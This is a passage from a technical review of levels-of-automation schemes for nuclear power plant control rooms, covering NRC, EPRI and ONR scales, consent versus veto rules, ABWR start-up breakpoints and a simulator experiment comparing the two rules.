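An accurate profile requires an engineer to tell the stages apart, and control-room work often mixes them. An operator who suspects a faulty level gauge might open a feedwater valve slightly to see whether the reading moves. Opening the valve is an action, but its purpose is to acquire information. Machines also combine stages. Before going on to the next step, the start-up program for the pump may check the oil pressure: it reads an instrument, compares the value with a limit and decides whether to proceed. All of this counts as carrying out the action in the table, because the program is rated by its part in the crew's task. An engineer who rated the program by its own task would produce a different profile.

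Parasuraman and colleagues conceded much of this in 2000. They had based the stages on a simple account of how people process information, from sensing to response, and they accepted that this account grossly simplified human thought, that the stages overlap in time, and that perception and action may run in cycles. They said they wanted a structure that was useful in practice and did not intend to settle how the mind works. This defence is reasonable, but it means the model should be judged by whether it helps engineers design better systems.

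The levels of automation at the four stages are not fully independent. A computer with authority to choose an action and take it immediately also needs a high level of automation for carrying it out. A machine's recommendation usually depends on its own diagnosis, although an operator could enter a different diagnosis and request a recommendation based on that. A design team therefore can't always change one stage without changing the others.

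In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies to raise a more serious difficulty. They agreed with David Kaber, who had reopened the debate about levels, that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. In process industries, protections, controllers and programs work together, and Jamieson and Skraaning found it speculative to assign a whole configuration to one level. Rating each stage separately would describe the configuration more closely, but in their view it would also push the field towards a separate account of every case, leaving designers without general predictions. For example, a finding about one of the 81 profiles need not hold for another.

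Wickens (2017) replied to Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could meet some of the concerns about its use in design. Slides from NASA present one simplification, which merges the four stages into two: assessing the situation, and deciding and acting. An engineer then has to distinguish only between diagnosing a situation and choosing a response. This distinction is sound, because a recommendation, unlike a diagnosis, depends on how much worse one mistake would be than another. But the simpler version puts a program that starts a pump on an operator's order in the same stage as a protection system that trips the reactor without one. Anyone reviewing a reactor design would still need to separate the two by asking who gives the order.

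## The five levels used in US nuclear safety review

The levels in the scale used by US nuclear reviewers differ mainly in who gives the order to act. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre, developed the scale in a project with the NRC around 2010. Earlier research for the NRC had ranked levels of automation among the most urgent human factors issues in new reactors. O'Hara and colleagues examined automatic systems in several new plant designs and in other industries, then looked for a way to describe them all that would help reviewers decide what to ask an applicant.

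The five levels are a modified version of a scale by Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who studied aircraft automation. Sheridan's levels were the obvious alternative, but Billings's scheme was judged better suited to the diverse uses of automation in nuclear plants.

### Billings's aviation scheme

Pilots bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, and US regulations give them almost unlimited authority to meet it. In NASA's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Billings reasoned from this that pilots must be in command, and that to command an operation they must be involved in it, which requires information. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which has to behave predictably enough for them to recognise a failure.

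Billings's scale had seven steps: direct manual control, assisted manual control, shared control, management by delegation, management by consent, management by exception and autonomous operation. Each describes how a pilot and a system work together over time, whereas the ten-level scale describes a single decision. This may be why Billings's scheme suited reactors. Starting up a plant takes a long series of actions, and a designer needs to state how the crew and the automation will work together throughout.

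The nuclear version has five levels, with no separate steps for assisted manual control or delegation, and it replaces "management" with "operation". It gives the machine more authority than Billings's principle of command suggests. O'Hara and colleagues agreed that people should generally be able to redirect or stop the automation, but accepted that it must start some actions itself, such as a scram, because a crew might not act reliably or in time.

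Basing the levels on aviation is convenient, but it is also a weakness. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues acknowledge in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that much of the basis for the NRC's human factors guidance comes from research in fields such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from experiments in a nuclear setting. Even if Billings's steps describe control-room work well, reactor crews may not respond to them as pilots do.

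### From manual to autonomous operation

O'Hara and Fleger set out the five levels in the current edition of the NRC's guidelines, NUREG-0700 Revision 3. The table paraphrases the tasks at each level and adds an example based on the falling water level in a steam generator.

| Level | Machine's tasks | Operators' tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | None | Perform every task | An operator starts the standby pump's oil supply, then the pump, then opens the outlet valve |
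| 2. Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Perform the others by hand | A program starts the oil supply and the pump, and an operator opens the valve |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Monitor closely, approve actions, and may give further commands | A program runs the whole start-up sequence once an operator authorises it |
| 4. Operation by exception | Runs essentially on its own unless particular situations arise | Approve critical decisions and may intervene | A program starts the pump when the water level falls, but stops and alerts the operator if the oil pressure is low |
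| 5. Autonomous operation | Runs entirely on its own; operators cannot normally disable it but may start it by hand | Monitor it, and act as backup if necessary, feasible and permitted | The protection system trips the reactor |

Level 3 includes a design that the ten-level scale leaves out, in which an operator picks a pump from a menu and a program starts it. The machine acts "when directed by operators to do so", whether or not it suggested the action. Level 3 also includes a program that proposes starting the pump and waits for approval. An operator who picks the pump has already worked out what the plant needs, while an operator who approves a proposal has to judge the machine's reasoning. A reviewer can't tell from the level alone which of these jobs the operator has.

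At level 4, an exception is a condition that interrupts the automation, although some other scales use the term for a machine that acts unless a person objects. O'Hara and Fleger illustrate the difference between levels 3 and 4 with plant start-up, which some new reactors divide into several sequences. At level 3, operation by consent, the automation completes one sequence and stops so that the operator can verify the result and authorise the next. At level 4, operation by exception, the automation verifies its own work and continues, stopping only if it encounters something unexpected. If its check misses a valve that has stuck half open, the operator has no scheduled pause in which to find the fault.

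Level 5 suits safety systems that do work no one expected a person to do. Automation is commonly defined as a machine doing what a person used to do. In *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) explain that the NRC dropped the reference to a person's former work from its definition because designers now create many functions specifically for machines.

The five levels omit the reporting rules that separate levels 7 to 10 of the older scale. O'Hara and Fleger instead advise that all automation should notify operators of important changes in its status, so a pump that started without notifying them would depart from the guidelines whatever its level. This avoids having to combine how much a machine may do and what it must report in a single ranking, which is where the order of the ten levels is weakest. However, the five levels give less detail about advice. A program that lists four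 possible responses and one that recommends a single response both seem to belong at level 2, since the machine does part of the work and the operator does the rest.

O'Hara and Fleger provide another scale for computer-based procedures, with four levels: manual, advisory, shared and automated. A reviewer can apply it to each of 15 functions, such as checking the conditions for a step, choosing the next step and operating equipment, so a system might be automated in reading plant data but only advisory in choosing what to do. An engineer who calls a procedure "shared" has to specify the scale, because "shared" is the second of five levels on the general scale and the third of four on this one.

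### The other five dimensions

Two systems at the same level can still give a crew different problems, so O'Hara and colleagues described automation along five other dimensions. These include its function, such as detecting a problem or planning a response, and its process, the control algorithm or decision logic that turns inputs into an output. They also include its modes, which are alternative ways of working that are active one at a time, and its flexibility, which is how much the division of work between people and machine can change during operation.

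The last dimension, reliability, is easy to measure only for simple tasks. An alarm system needs at least two figures, one for missed alarms and one for false alarms. O'Hara and colleagues found it harder even to define a suitable measure for a program that diagnoses faults.

A single level may not fully describe a system. For example, a computer-based procedure normally runs a series of steps and then stops, which is operation by consent (Level 3). It changes to shared operation when operators choose to control each transition themselves, even though the plant and the written procedure stay the same. A full description therefore also has to state which other levels are available and what can cause a change.

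Operators who change the level of automation themselves know that it has changed, but making the change takes time, and they may be too busy when the automation would help most. A change that the system makes by itself, perhaps because it detects a high workload, takes no effort, but the crew may not notice it. O'Hara and Fleger therefore advise that the crew should get enough warning to override such a change, and a confirmation once it has happened.

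The six dimensions overlap in practice, although O'Hara and colleagues called them independent. For example, the same automation may be more reliable in one mode than in another. Experiments have often varied level and function together, which makes it hard to tell which affected the operators.

*Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015), from Idaho National Laboratory, adopted the five levels because they were tailored to the nuclear industry, but sorted the dimensions into two groups. It treated reliability, process and mode as properties of the automation itself, which designers would choose mainly to make the machine work well. Level, function and flexibility belonged to the design of its collaboration with people. The distinction is useful because a design team would not make a system less reliable to keep its operators alert, and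 would have to change something else, such as the level or the display.

### Why a mode is not a level

O'Hara and colleagues use the example of a navigation device to explain modes. The device can plan a route for a driver or a pedestrian, and the two routes may be very different because one-way streets constrain only drivers. The level of automation is the same in both modes because the person enters a destination and the device plans the route.

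The reactor equivalent is the mode switch of a boiling-water reactor, in which the cooling water boils in the reactor vessel. The switch has four positions: shutdown, refuel, start-up and hot standby, and run. In run mode, the instruments that measure average power can trigger a scram, while the system bypasses the scram signals from the intermediate-range instruments. In start-up mode, the intermediate-range signals are active, and the system bypasses some of the other scram signals below a set pressure. The switch changes which readings can cause a scram but not who decides, because the protection system acts on any active signal without approval.

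By contrast, when operators take control of each transition in the computer-based procedure, the goal and steps stay the same, but a person makes decisions that the software made before. A reviewer can usually tell a change of mode from a change of level by asking whether the division of work has changed.

This test doesn't always match the way engineers talk. A feedwater controller may have settings called "automatic mode" and "manual mode", although switching between them changes the level of automation by the NRC's definition. O'Hara and Fleger also advise showing operators how a new mode changes their responsibilities, so they evidently expect some mode changes to affect the division of work.

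### What a reviewer does with the scale

Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes explain in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* that NRC reviewers use one document to evaluate how an applicant designed the control room and another, NUREG-0700, to evaluate the finished design. In the process review, they check that the applicant has assigned functions to levels of automation and given a technical basis for the assignments, such as successful experience with an earlier plant.

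Suppose that an applicant proposes to automate plant start-up and chooses operation by consent. NUREG-0700 has three guidelines specific to this level. The reviewer checks whether the display shows:

- everything that the automation has done and still has to do;
- the information that an operator needs to decide whether to let it continue;
- the valid options at each stopping point, such as continuing, returning to an earlier task or skipping one, and what each would entail.

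If the applicant chose operation by exception instead, the reviewer would check whether the display identifies the exception, gives the operator enough information to evaluate it and shows the valid options. For shared operation, the only specific guideline covers the information people and the machine need to coordinate, such as a notice that one has to wait for the other.

Only six of the more than 50 guidelines on automation are specific to a level, so reviewers ask mostly the same questions at every level. Manual operation needs no level-specific guidelines, and O'Hara and Fleger rely on the general ones for autonomous operation. The general guidelines cover, for example, whether operators can see the automation's current goal, learn that it has failed to start, and question the basis for its recommendations.

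The scale doesn't specify which level an applicant should choose for a given function, and a higher level doesn't by itself count in a design's favor. The guidelines also aren't legally binding. O'Hara and Fleger write that a review criterion "is not a requirement", and reviewers may accept a design that departs from one.

The guidance is weakest for systems that change level during operation. Higgins and colleagues compared it with the features of such systems and found it sufficient for reviewing how operators monitor them and detect their failures, but not for reviewing the arrangements a system can switch between or the conditions that trigger a switch. If a computer-based procedure moved from consent to shared operation by itself, a reviewer would know what to ask about each level but would have much less help judging whether the system had changed at the right time.

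### The scale that EPRI used

The nuclear industry does not always use the NRC's scale. In *Landscape of Automation in Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) rated plant technologies on Kaber and Endsley's ten-level scale. The table shows who performs that scale's four functions at each level. Monitoring includes collecting data, and generating means working out options from the data.

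| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
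| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

EPRI warns that a higher number does not necessarily mean a system is closer to full automation. With three exceptions, the higher of any two levels gives the computer a larger part in at least one of the four functions and a smaller part in none. From level 3 to level 4, the computer gains a share in generating options but no longer does the implementing alone. From 6 to 7, it takes over generating options but loses its share in selecting them. From 7 to 8, it takes over selecting but has to share the generating again.

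EPRI's ratings also show that real equipment can fall between the levels. For example, some sensors continuously check the turbine's lubricating oil for water, dirt and changes in viscosity. EPRI rates this as level 2 because the computer helps with monitoring, while people decide what to do about an irregular reading. But at level 2 the computer also helps to carry out the decision, and in this example people do that themselves, for instance by submitting a work order. No level has the computer share the monitoring while people do everything else, so level 2 is only the nearest match.

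EPRI gives the same rating to cameras used to look for steam leaks, although these are less mature and need more manual work. It cautions that a low level means only that the computer has a limited part in the task, not that the technology is immature.

Kaber and Endsley's scale was probably more useful for EPRI's purpose than the NRC's. EPRI was surveying maintenance, inspection and office work as well as plant operation, and it found that people and technology shared responsibility in every application it discussed. The NRC's scale would have put many of these applications at level 2, without showing which part of the work the computer did. However, Kaber and Endsley's scale omits distinctions that are important in a safety review. When a person selects an option and a computer implements it, the scale doesn't show whether the person chose freely among several options or approved a single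 recommendation. It also has no level for a machine that hands control to a person only in exceptional conditions.

### The 2025 staff review and the status of the guidelines

NRC staff have since examined whether newer research could improve the agency's guidance on function allocation, whose main technical basis dates from 1983. In the 2025 review by Dickerson and colleagues, 91 per cent of the sources discussed level-of-automation frameworks, and most of the qualitative methods derived from the two classic models. The NRC's scale therefore differs from those used in much of the research, and a finding about "level 5" in an experiment may not apply to the NRC's level 5.

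The 91 per cent figure applies to the sources the staff selected and may not hold for the whole literature. To keep the work manageable, they excluded the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000, which affected broad topics such as levels of automation. They still had 8,729 titles to screen. They then found 44 more sources by searching the reference lists of those they had accepted, a method that favours work other researchers already cite. They also left out research on driving because they considered it too different from controlling a nuclear process.

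Dickerson and colleagues questioned whether the older methods still suit digital control rooms, and a 2025 conference paper, *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance for Nuclear Power Plants*, addresses the same problem. So far, this work has not replaced the five levels. Revision 3 of O'Hara and Fleger's guidelines was the latest on the NRC's list in November 2025 and was still on the NRC's website in August 2026.

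### British guidance without a fixed scale

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) doesn't prescribe a scale. ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023) advises inspectors to check that a company has chosen a suitable framework. It lists seven possible arrangements "purely for utility and inspector understanding", and says that others may be equally good.

Three of the seven levels in ONR's list are forms of manual control: on the spot, from a distance, and from a distance with technology that amplifies or limits the operator's commands. The next two are sequences. The operator starts the first after noticing the need for it, while the machine recommends the second and the operator then permits it or carries it out. The NRC's level 3 can cover both, so ONR's list shows more clearly whether the operator or the machine recognised the need to act. The last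 two levels are fully automatic control, one that informs the operator and one that works unnoticed in the background. ONR's list has no equivalent of operation by exception.

ONR also uses four stages with the same names as those of Parasuraman and colleagues, but credits them to Billings's 1997 book on aviation automation.

ONR's list includes automation that works without the operator's knowledge, but under the same guidance automation should not operate or fail silently, so being on the list doesn't make an arrangement acceptable. ONR's safety principles limit the choice of automation more directly than any scale. For faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and work without human action.

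## Approval before action and the power to veto

For faults that leave the crew time to act, a designer still has to decide what the automation does if nobody responds. In the 2000 wording of the ten-level scale, level 5 is operation by consent, in which the automation acts only if the operator approves. Level 6 is a veto rule, in which the automation carries out an announced action unless the operator stops it within a limited time, called the veto window. If a busy operator doesn't respond, the standby feedwater pump stays off at level 5 but starts at level 6.

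Checking what equipment does when the operator doesn't respond shows which rule it follows. Both rules give the same result when the operator answers every message in time, so a demonstration with an attentive operator won't reveal the difference.

An operator's silence doesn't necessarily mean agreement. The operator may not have seen the message, may still be checking the instruments, or may be on the telephone to someone standing next to the pump. The software normally can't distinguish these cases, and under a veto rule it starts the pump in all of them, even if the person on the telephone has just reported a damaged bearing.

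Descriptions of equipment often omit whether operators must approve an action or can veto it. According to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, the sequence automation at the Swedish reactor Ringhals 2 issues commands in the correct order, checks that the plant carries them out, and alerts the staff to problems. This description would fit a system that waits for approval before each group of commands, one that announces the commands and allows time to object, or one that proceeds without doing either.

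### Two meanings of "exception"

The label "operation by exception" is also ambiguous, because the NRC has used it for two different rules. In NUREG-0700, the automation runs essentially on its own except in particular situations, when operators must approve critical decisions. Watkins and colleagues, most of them NRC staff, tested "management by exception" in a simulator and cited NUREG-0700 for the definition, but in their experiment the automation carried out each step unless the participant overrode it within a set time.

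| Rule | Routine step, operator silent | Critical decision in an unusual situation, operator silent |
|---|---|---|
| Operation by consent | The machine waits | The machine waits |
| Operation by exception in NUREG-0700 | The machine acts | The machine waits |
| Management by exception in the experiment | The machine acts when the veto window closes | The machine acts when the veto window closes |

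The two versions of exception therefore set opposite rules for critical decisions, where a mistake is likely to matter most. Watkins and colleagues also describe the automation as advancing "unless an error was detected", which could fit either version. The rule resembles the one in NUREG-0700 if the machine detects the error and stops, but it is a veto if the participant has to detect the error.

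NUREG-0700 and the experiment define operation by exception differently, so the same design can get different labels. Suppose a program starts the standby pump whenever the water level falls, without a countdown, but stops and asks for approval if the oil pressure is low. This is operation by exception under NUREG-0700 but not under the experiment's definition, because the operator has no time to veto the routine steps and has to consent to the unusual one. Now suppose the program instead announces every step 20 seconds ahead and proceeds unless the operator objects, even when the oil pressure is low. This fits the experiment's definition exactly but not NUREG-0700's, because nobody has to approve the critical decision.

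The veto meaning has spread beyond the NRC's experiment. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) also defines exception as execution unless the operator vetoes it, and treats this as equivalent to the level of the same name in NUREG-0700. An engineer who compares such systems, or applies experimental results to them, needs to check what "exception" means in each case. A specification can avoid the ambiguity by stating, for each kind of step, what the machine does if the operator doesn't respond.

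### What one approval covers

Designers need rules of this kind for procedure-based automation, in which a computer-based procedure executes a sequence of control actions itself. *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) reproduces a classification of these procedures from IEEE 1786, an engineering standard. Only the most automated of the three types can operate equipment from within the procedure and carry out a predefined sequence of steps on an operator's command. The designer still has to decide how much a single command authorises.

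If the operator approves each step of the standby pump's start-up program, they can check the oil pressure before authorising the pump. If one approval covers the whole block, the program has to check the pressure itself and stop if it is too low. Approving each step gives the operator more chances to catch a fault but takes longer. At 20 seconds per approval, a procedure of 60 steps needs 20 minutes for the approvals alone, while the same procedure in 12 blocks of five steps needs four minutes.

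The boundary between blocks is a hold point, where the automation must stop until an operator authorises it to continue. Hold points are most useful before an action that is hard to undo, or after one whose result the operator can check. A hold point between starting the oil supply and starting the pump meets both conditions, since a pump that runs without oil may be damaged and the oil pressure is easy to read. A hold point halfway through a valve's movement would give the operator little to check.

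A sequence also needs conditions that can stop it at any point. The designer has to specify which readings trigger a stop and what state the plant is left in. Stopping with the oil supply running and the pump off is harmless, but stopping with the pump running against a closed valve may damage the pump. O'Hara and colleagues advise that automation should degrade safely when it becomes unreliable and notify people early enough for them to become more involved. In the pump example, an alarm that sounds only after the program has stopped would be too late.

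Someone must also have the authority to approve and interrupt the automation's actions. Gertman and colleagues describe a procedure system in which only the operator with the right identifier can take control. A shutdown procedure may take 14 to 18 hours, which is longer than a shift, so the next operator may be unable to override the automation if nobody transfers the identifier. They also raise, but do not answer, the question of whether an override should need the supervisor's agreement. Requiring agreement could prevent a hasty mistake. But under a veto rule, where the automation acts unless someone stops it in time, getting agreement could use up the time available to stop a mistaken action.

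NUREG-0700's guidelines for consent already cover the tasks done and remaining, the information for the decision, and the options at each stopping point. Gertman and colleagues proposed 13 further guidelines for computer-based procedures. Several would help an operator judge a proposal:

- The goal of an automated sequence and its progress towards that goal should be available.
- The operator should be able to call up the detailed logic or calculations.
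- The operator should be able to call up figures for how reliably the system makes and carries out decisions.
- The system should show what overriding a sequence would affect.

Another of the 13 guidelines works better under consent than under a veto. It says that the system should ask for confirmation when an operator interrupts an automatic sequence, in case the interruption was accidental. If the operator has only five seconds to veto an action, answering "Are you sure?" may take most of that time. A designer could let the first press pause the countdown and then ask for confirmation, which guards against accidental interruptions without making deliberate ones too late.

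### Breakpoints in the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor

The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR) uses approval by blocks. GE-Hitachi's *ABWR Design Control Document Tier 2 Chapter 7 Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2019) describes its start-up automation. A top-level controller, the Power Generation Control System, contains the sequences for normal start-up, shutdown and changes in power. It sends commands and set points to the controllers of individual systems, which operate the equipment.

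The operator's console has a series of breakpoint controls. When the plant meets all the prerequisites for a breakpoint, the system gives a permissive, a signal that the next sequence may begin. The operator verifies this and starts the sequence. The automation then sends commands, for example to a power regulator that can move the control rods or change the flow of water through the core, but not both at once. If the operator does nothing at a breakpoint, the next sequence does not begin. The breakpoints therefore amount to operation by consent, although the operator starts a sequence rather than accepting the machine's proposal.

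Once a sequence has started, the automation continues without further approval unless the operator stops it, which the operator can do at any time. This power to interrupt is weaker than a veto at level 6, because the operator may be stopping an action that has already begun.

The automation also halts the operation in progress on its own if conditions become abnormal during a sequence, then switches to manual mode and sounds an alarm. In GE-Hitachi's *ABWR Design Control Document Tier 2 Chapter 18 Human Factors Engineering* (2019), a scram or a turbine trip has the same effect. The individual plant systems then respond through their own logic, and the operator may restart the automatic sequence when conditions permit. The protection system that scrams the reactor is completely separate from the start-up automation.

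The start-up automation can't directly change the status of a safety-related system. When a sequence requires such a change, or a change in the position of the reactor mode switch, the system prompts the operator to make it by hand and continues once the operator has finished. The crew can also choose a semi-automatic mode, in which the software gives guidance but takes no control actions, or work entirely by hand. No single level of automation describes the whole start-up, because it can include manual actions, consent at the breakpoints and long stretches of automatic control.

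*ABWR初号機の計測制御技術* (吉田, 鈴木 and colleagues, 1995), an article by Hitachi engineers, lists the tasks Hitachi automated at unit 7 of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan. They include raising the reactor's pressure, operating the turbine and generator, and switching feedwater pumps. In Hitachi's previous control room system, the software only gave guidance on changing power with the control rods. At unit 7, it determines whether the reactor has reached criticality (the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself), decides whether to withdraw rods, and commands the rod drives. The engineers tested the control method by linking it to a simulation of the core.

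In principle, operators at unit 7 run each system with a physical switch that takes its equipment through a sequence, and they use touch screens to operate individual components. This is consistent with approval by blocks. However, 吉田 and colleagues don't mention breakpoints, so the arrangement of prerequisites, permissive and operator start is documented for GE-Hitachi's design but not for unit 7.

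The design document also does not show that this arrangement is beneficial. GE-Hitachi leaves it to any company applying for a licence to build and operate the plant to evaluate how the automation affects the operators' reliability and to consider malfunctions of the start-up automation. The breakpoints ensure that an operator acts before each sequence begins, but the operator may do so without checking the plant carefully.

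### Weighing a wrong action against a missed one

A calculation can show when consent is worth the delay it causes. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from a plant. Suppose a program makes 10,000 proposals, of which 2 per cent are wrong. The operator responds in time to 90 per cent of all proposals. Among those, the operator rejects 70 per cent of the wrong ones and none of the right ones.

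There are 200 wrong proposals and 9,800 right ones. The operator responds in time to 180 of the wrong proposals, recognizes 126 of those as wrong and misses 54. The operator does not respond in time to the other 20 wrong proposals or to 980 of the right ones.

| Result per 10,000 proposals | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions carried out | 54 (0.54%) | 74 (0.74%) |
| Right actions missed | 980 (9.8%) | 0 |

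Under consent, the only wrong actions that go ahead are the 54 undetected ones. Under a veto, the 20 that got no response go ahead too. Consent therefore prevents 20 more wrong actions than a veto but also blocks 980 right ones. It is the better rule only if a wrong action does more than 980 / 20 = 49 times as much harm as a missed right one.

This break-even ratio does not depend on the operator's response rate or skill at spotting errors. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong and *r* the share that get a response in time. The rules differ only when the operator is silent. Requiring consent then blocks wrong actions in *e*(1 − *r*) of all proposals and right ones in (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*). The factor (1 − *r*) cancels, so the break-even ratio is (1 − *e*) / *e*. If the program improves until one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the ratio rises to 999. A more reliable program strengthens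 the case for a veto, because fewer wrong actions go ahead when the operator is silent.

The result depends on several assumptions. A wrong action's harm is measured against doing nothing, and taking a needed action late does as much harm as never taking it. Nobody corrects a wrong or missed action afterwards. The operator responds just as often and spots just as many errors under both rules, and is equally likely to stay silent whether a proposal is right or wrong.

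The last assumption is doubtful in an emergency, when the program is more likely to be wrong and the operator is more likely to be busy. Suppose that 100 of the 200 wrong proposals go unanswered, while the total number of unanswered proposals stays at 1,000. Requiring consent then prevents 100 wrong actions and misses 900 right ones, and the break-even ratio falls from 49 to 9. The ratio depends on the error rate among unanswered proposals, which may be much higher than the program's average.

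The result can change in either direction if operators are more vigilant under one rule than the other. If a veto rule makes them less attentive and they spot only 35 per cent of wrong proposals, 137 wrong actions get through instead of 74, and the break-even ratio falls to about 12. If requiring consent makes them less careful instead, and they spot fewer than about 59 per cent of wrong proposals under consent but still 70 per cent under a veto, consent lets through more wrong actions and also misses more right ones.

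The harm from a wrong action or a missed one differs greatly between tasks. Starting a standby pump needlessly usually does little harm, while failing to start it may lead to a reactor trip, so a veto rule could make sense. During a normal plant start-up, a missed approval usually causes only a delay, since the operator can authorise the next sequence an hour later, and the loss is mainly electricity. Withdrawing control rods wrongly could be far more serious, even with the protection system as a backup. This supports requiring the operator's consent at the ABWR's breakpoints.

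A recent restart shows that operators accept such delays. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Kashiwazaki Kariwa 6 reboots after delay*, TEPCO began restarting unit 6, also an ABWR, on 21 January and shut it down the next day after an alarm. The alarm had detected slight changes in the current in one cable, still within the range considered safe. TEPCO changed the alarm setting and later restarted the reactor, which the company's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station* lists as operating. The shutdown was costly and, in hindsight, avoidable, but it let people investigate without hurry.

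A designer can also reduce the number of cases in which the operator does not respond. A longer veto window gives the operator more time, but it delays every correct action unless the operator can approve early. When the system needs approval to act, repeating the request or making it louder may get an answer from an operator who missed it the first time. If the operator answered every proposal in time, requiring approval and allowing a veto would give identical results.

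### When approval becomes a formality

The case for consent depends on operators thinking before they approve. But an operator who has approved hundreds of correct proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and an operator approves ten a week, a wrong one appears about once every two years. Approval may then become a habit, which would leave the plant with the delays of consent but no effective check.

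This kind of complacency may be a particular risk in a nuclear plant. Watkins and colleagues expect nuclear automation to be very reliable, so people who believe that automation either works or doesn't may assume that it never fails. The researchers also see a case for intermediate levels of automation, which may keep operators involved. But an operator who has to press a button can do so without paying attention.

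Computer-based procedures may also remove a check that paper procedures provide. Gertman and colleagues point out that crews using paper say the procedure's status and the necessary actions aloud, so a second person may catch a mistake. That exchange may disappear when a screen shows each operator this information directly. An operator who approves an action alone then has to check it more carefully to provide the same protection.

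An operator who has to approve 60 routine valve movements will probably stop reading the messages. One response is to ask for fewer approvals and put them where there is something to decide. At the end of a plant heat-up, for example, the operator can compare the temperature, pressure and water level with the conditions for the next phase before approving. But the automation then carries out more steps between approvals, and an error may go unnoticed until the next hold point, so this works only with good conditions for stopping the automation.

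The operator also needs evidence that the program hasn't already used. At an ABWR breakpoint, the automation has checked the prerequisites before it gives the permissive. If the operator verifies them from a list of green marks on the same computer, a faulty sensor can mislead both. A reading from a separate instrument would be a better check, as would a question about something the software can't detect, such as whether maintenance workers have finished with a pump. Seeing the reasoning behind the proposal can also help, but only if the operator has time to follow it.

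Displaying the automation's reliability has a less certain effect. O'Hara and colleagues want operators to know when they can rely on the automation and when it needs closer oversight. A single figure of 99.9 per cent may encourage them to approve everything, but a warning that the program often misdiagnoses a particular fault gives them a reason to look more closely when that fault is possible.

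A more demanding design makes the operator do part of the work before seeing the proposal, such as entering a diagnosis or choosing the next sequence from several. The program then flags any disagreement. This makes the operator less likely to approve out of habit, but it adds workload and takes time, so it suits a start-up better than a fast-moving fault.

The evidence for these remedies is limited. Gertman and colleagues based their guidelines on published research and discussions with experts, and acknowledged that much of the technical basis came from older control rooms or other industries. A design team can test its own version by inserting wrong proposals into simulator runs and counting how many the operators reject, but to get enough cases it has to make errors far more common than in the plant. Operators who see a wrong proposal every hour will probably be more suspicious than those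 who haven't seen one for two years, so the trial is likely to overestimate how many they would catch in normal operation.

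## Experiments comparing approval with veto

The choice between requiring approval and allowing a veto depends partly on how carefully operators check proposals under each rule. Watkins and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in a nuclear setting, as Experiment 6 of a series for the NRC. They called the veto rule "management by exception."

### A loss-of-power procedure under both rules

The participants were 45 students at the University of Central Florida, with an average age of 21 and no experience of nuclear control systems. After slides, a demonstration and hands-on practice, they were to work through the same emergency procedure twice, once under each rule. The researchers balanced the order of the rules so that practice on the first run would not favour either one.

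The procedure was adapted from one for a loss of all alternating-current power and had 25 steps. In 17 checking steps, participants found an instrument or control and confirmed that it was in the required state. In four detection steps, they watched one instrument for a change. In the other four, called response steps, they found a control and moved it, for example to open or shut a valve. Throughout the run, participants also watched 12 gauges and tapped the label of any that fell below 20 per cent, which happened ten times. Slow taps would be a sign that the procedure was taking up most of their attention.

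The automation supported every step but gave a wrong result in two of the checking steps, so it was right 92 per cent of the time. The researchers told participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect. They had removed the physics from the simulator to make every run the same, so approving a wrong result could not make the simulated plant worse.

### One set of data in three publications

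*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) also compares consent with exception, but it uses the same data as the study described above, so it is not independent confirmation. The average workload scores match to the second decimal place, as do the correlations between trust measures, and one table has the same misprint. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) had already reported part of the results, with 44 students and the same average workload scores. The three publications therefore count as one experiment.

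The papers describe the crew arrangement slightly differently. Watkins and colleagues write that each participant belonged to a crew of three, with researchers playing the other two roles from a script. Lin and colleagues write that the operator performed alone, and Schreck and colleagues also list the participants as working individually. The difference matters when applying the results to a real control room, where a colleague might catch a mistaken approval.

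Lin and colleagues concluded that the level of automation had minimal effects on workload, while Schreck and colleagues emphasized that under the veto rule workload was higher on some measures and lower on one. Both descriptions are defensible because the overall workload score changed little, while several narrower measures changed more.

### Faster responses and more time pressure

The table combines results from Watkins and colleagues and from Schreck and colleagues. Participants rated workload from 0 to 100 after each run. Temporal demand is the part of that rating that covers time pressure.

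| Measure | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time, steps and gauges together | 8.76 s | 7.31 s |
| Response time, checking steps | 6.07 s | 4.66 s |
| Response time, response steps | 8.63 s | 6.87 s |
| Response time, gauges | 12.49 s | 10.06 s |
| Gauge drops acknowledged | 59% | 65% |
| Temporal demand | 19.14 | 28.06 |
| Overall workload | 22.21 | 25.43 |

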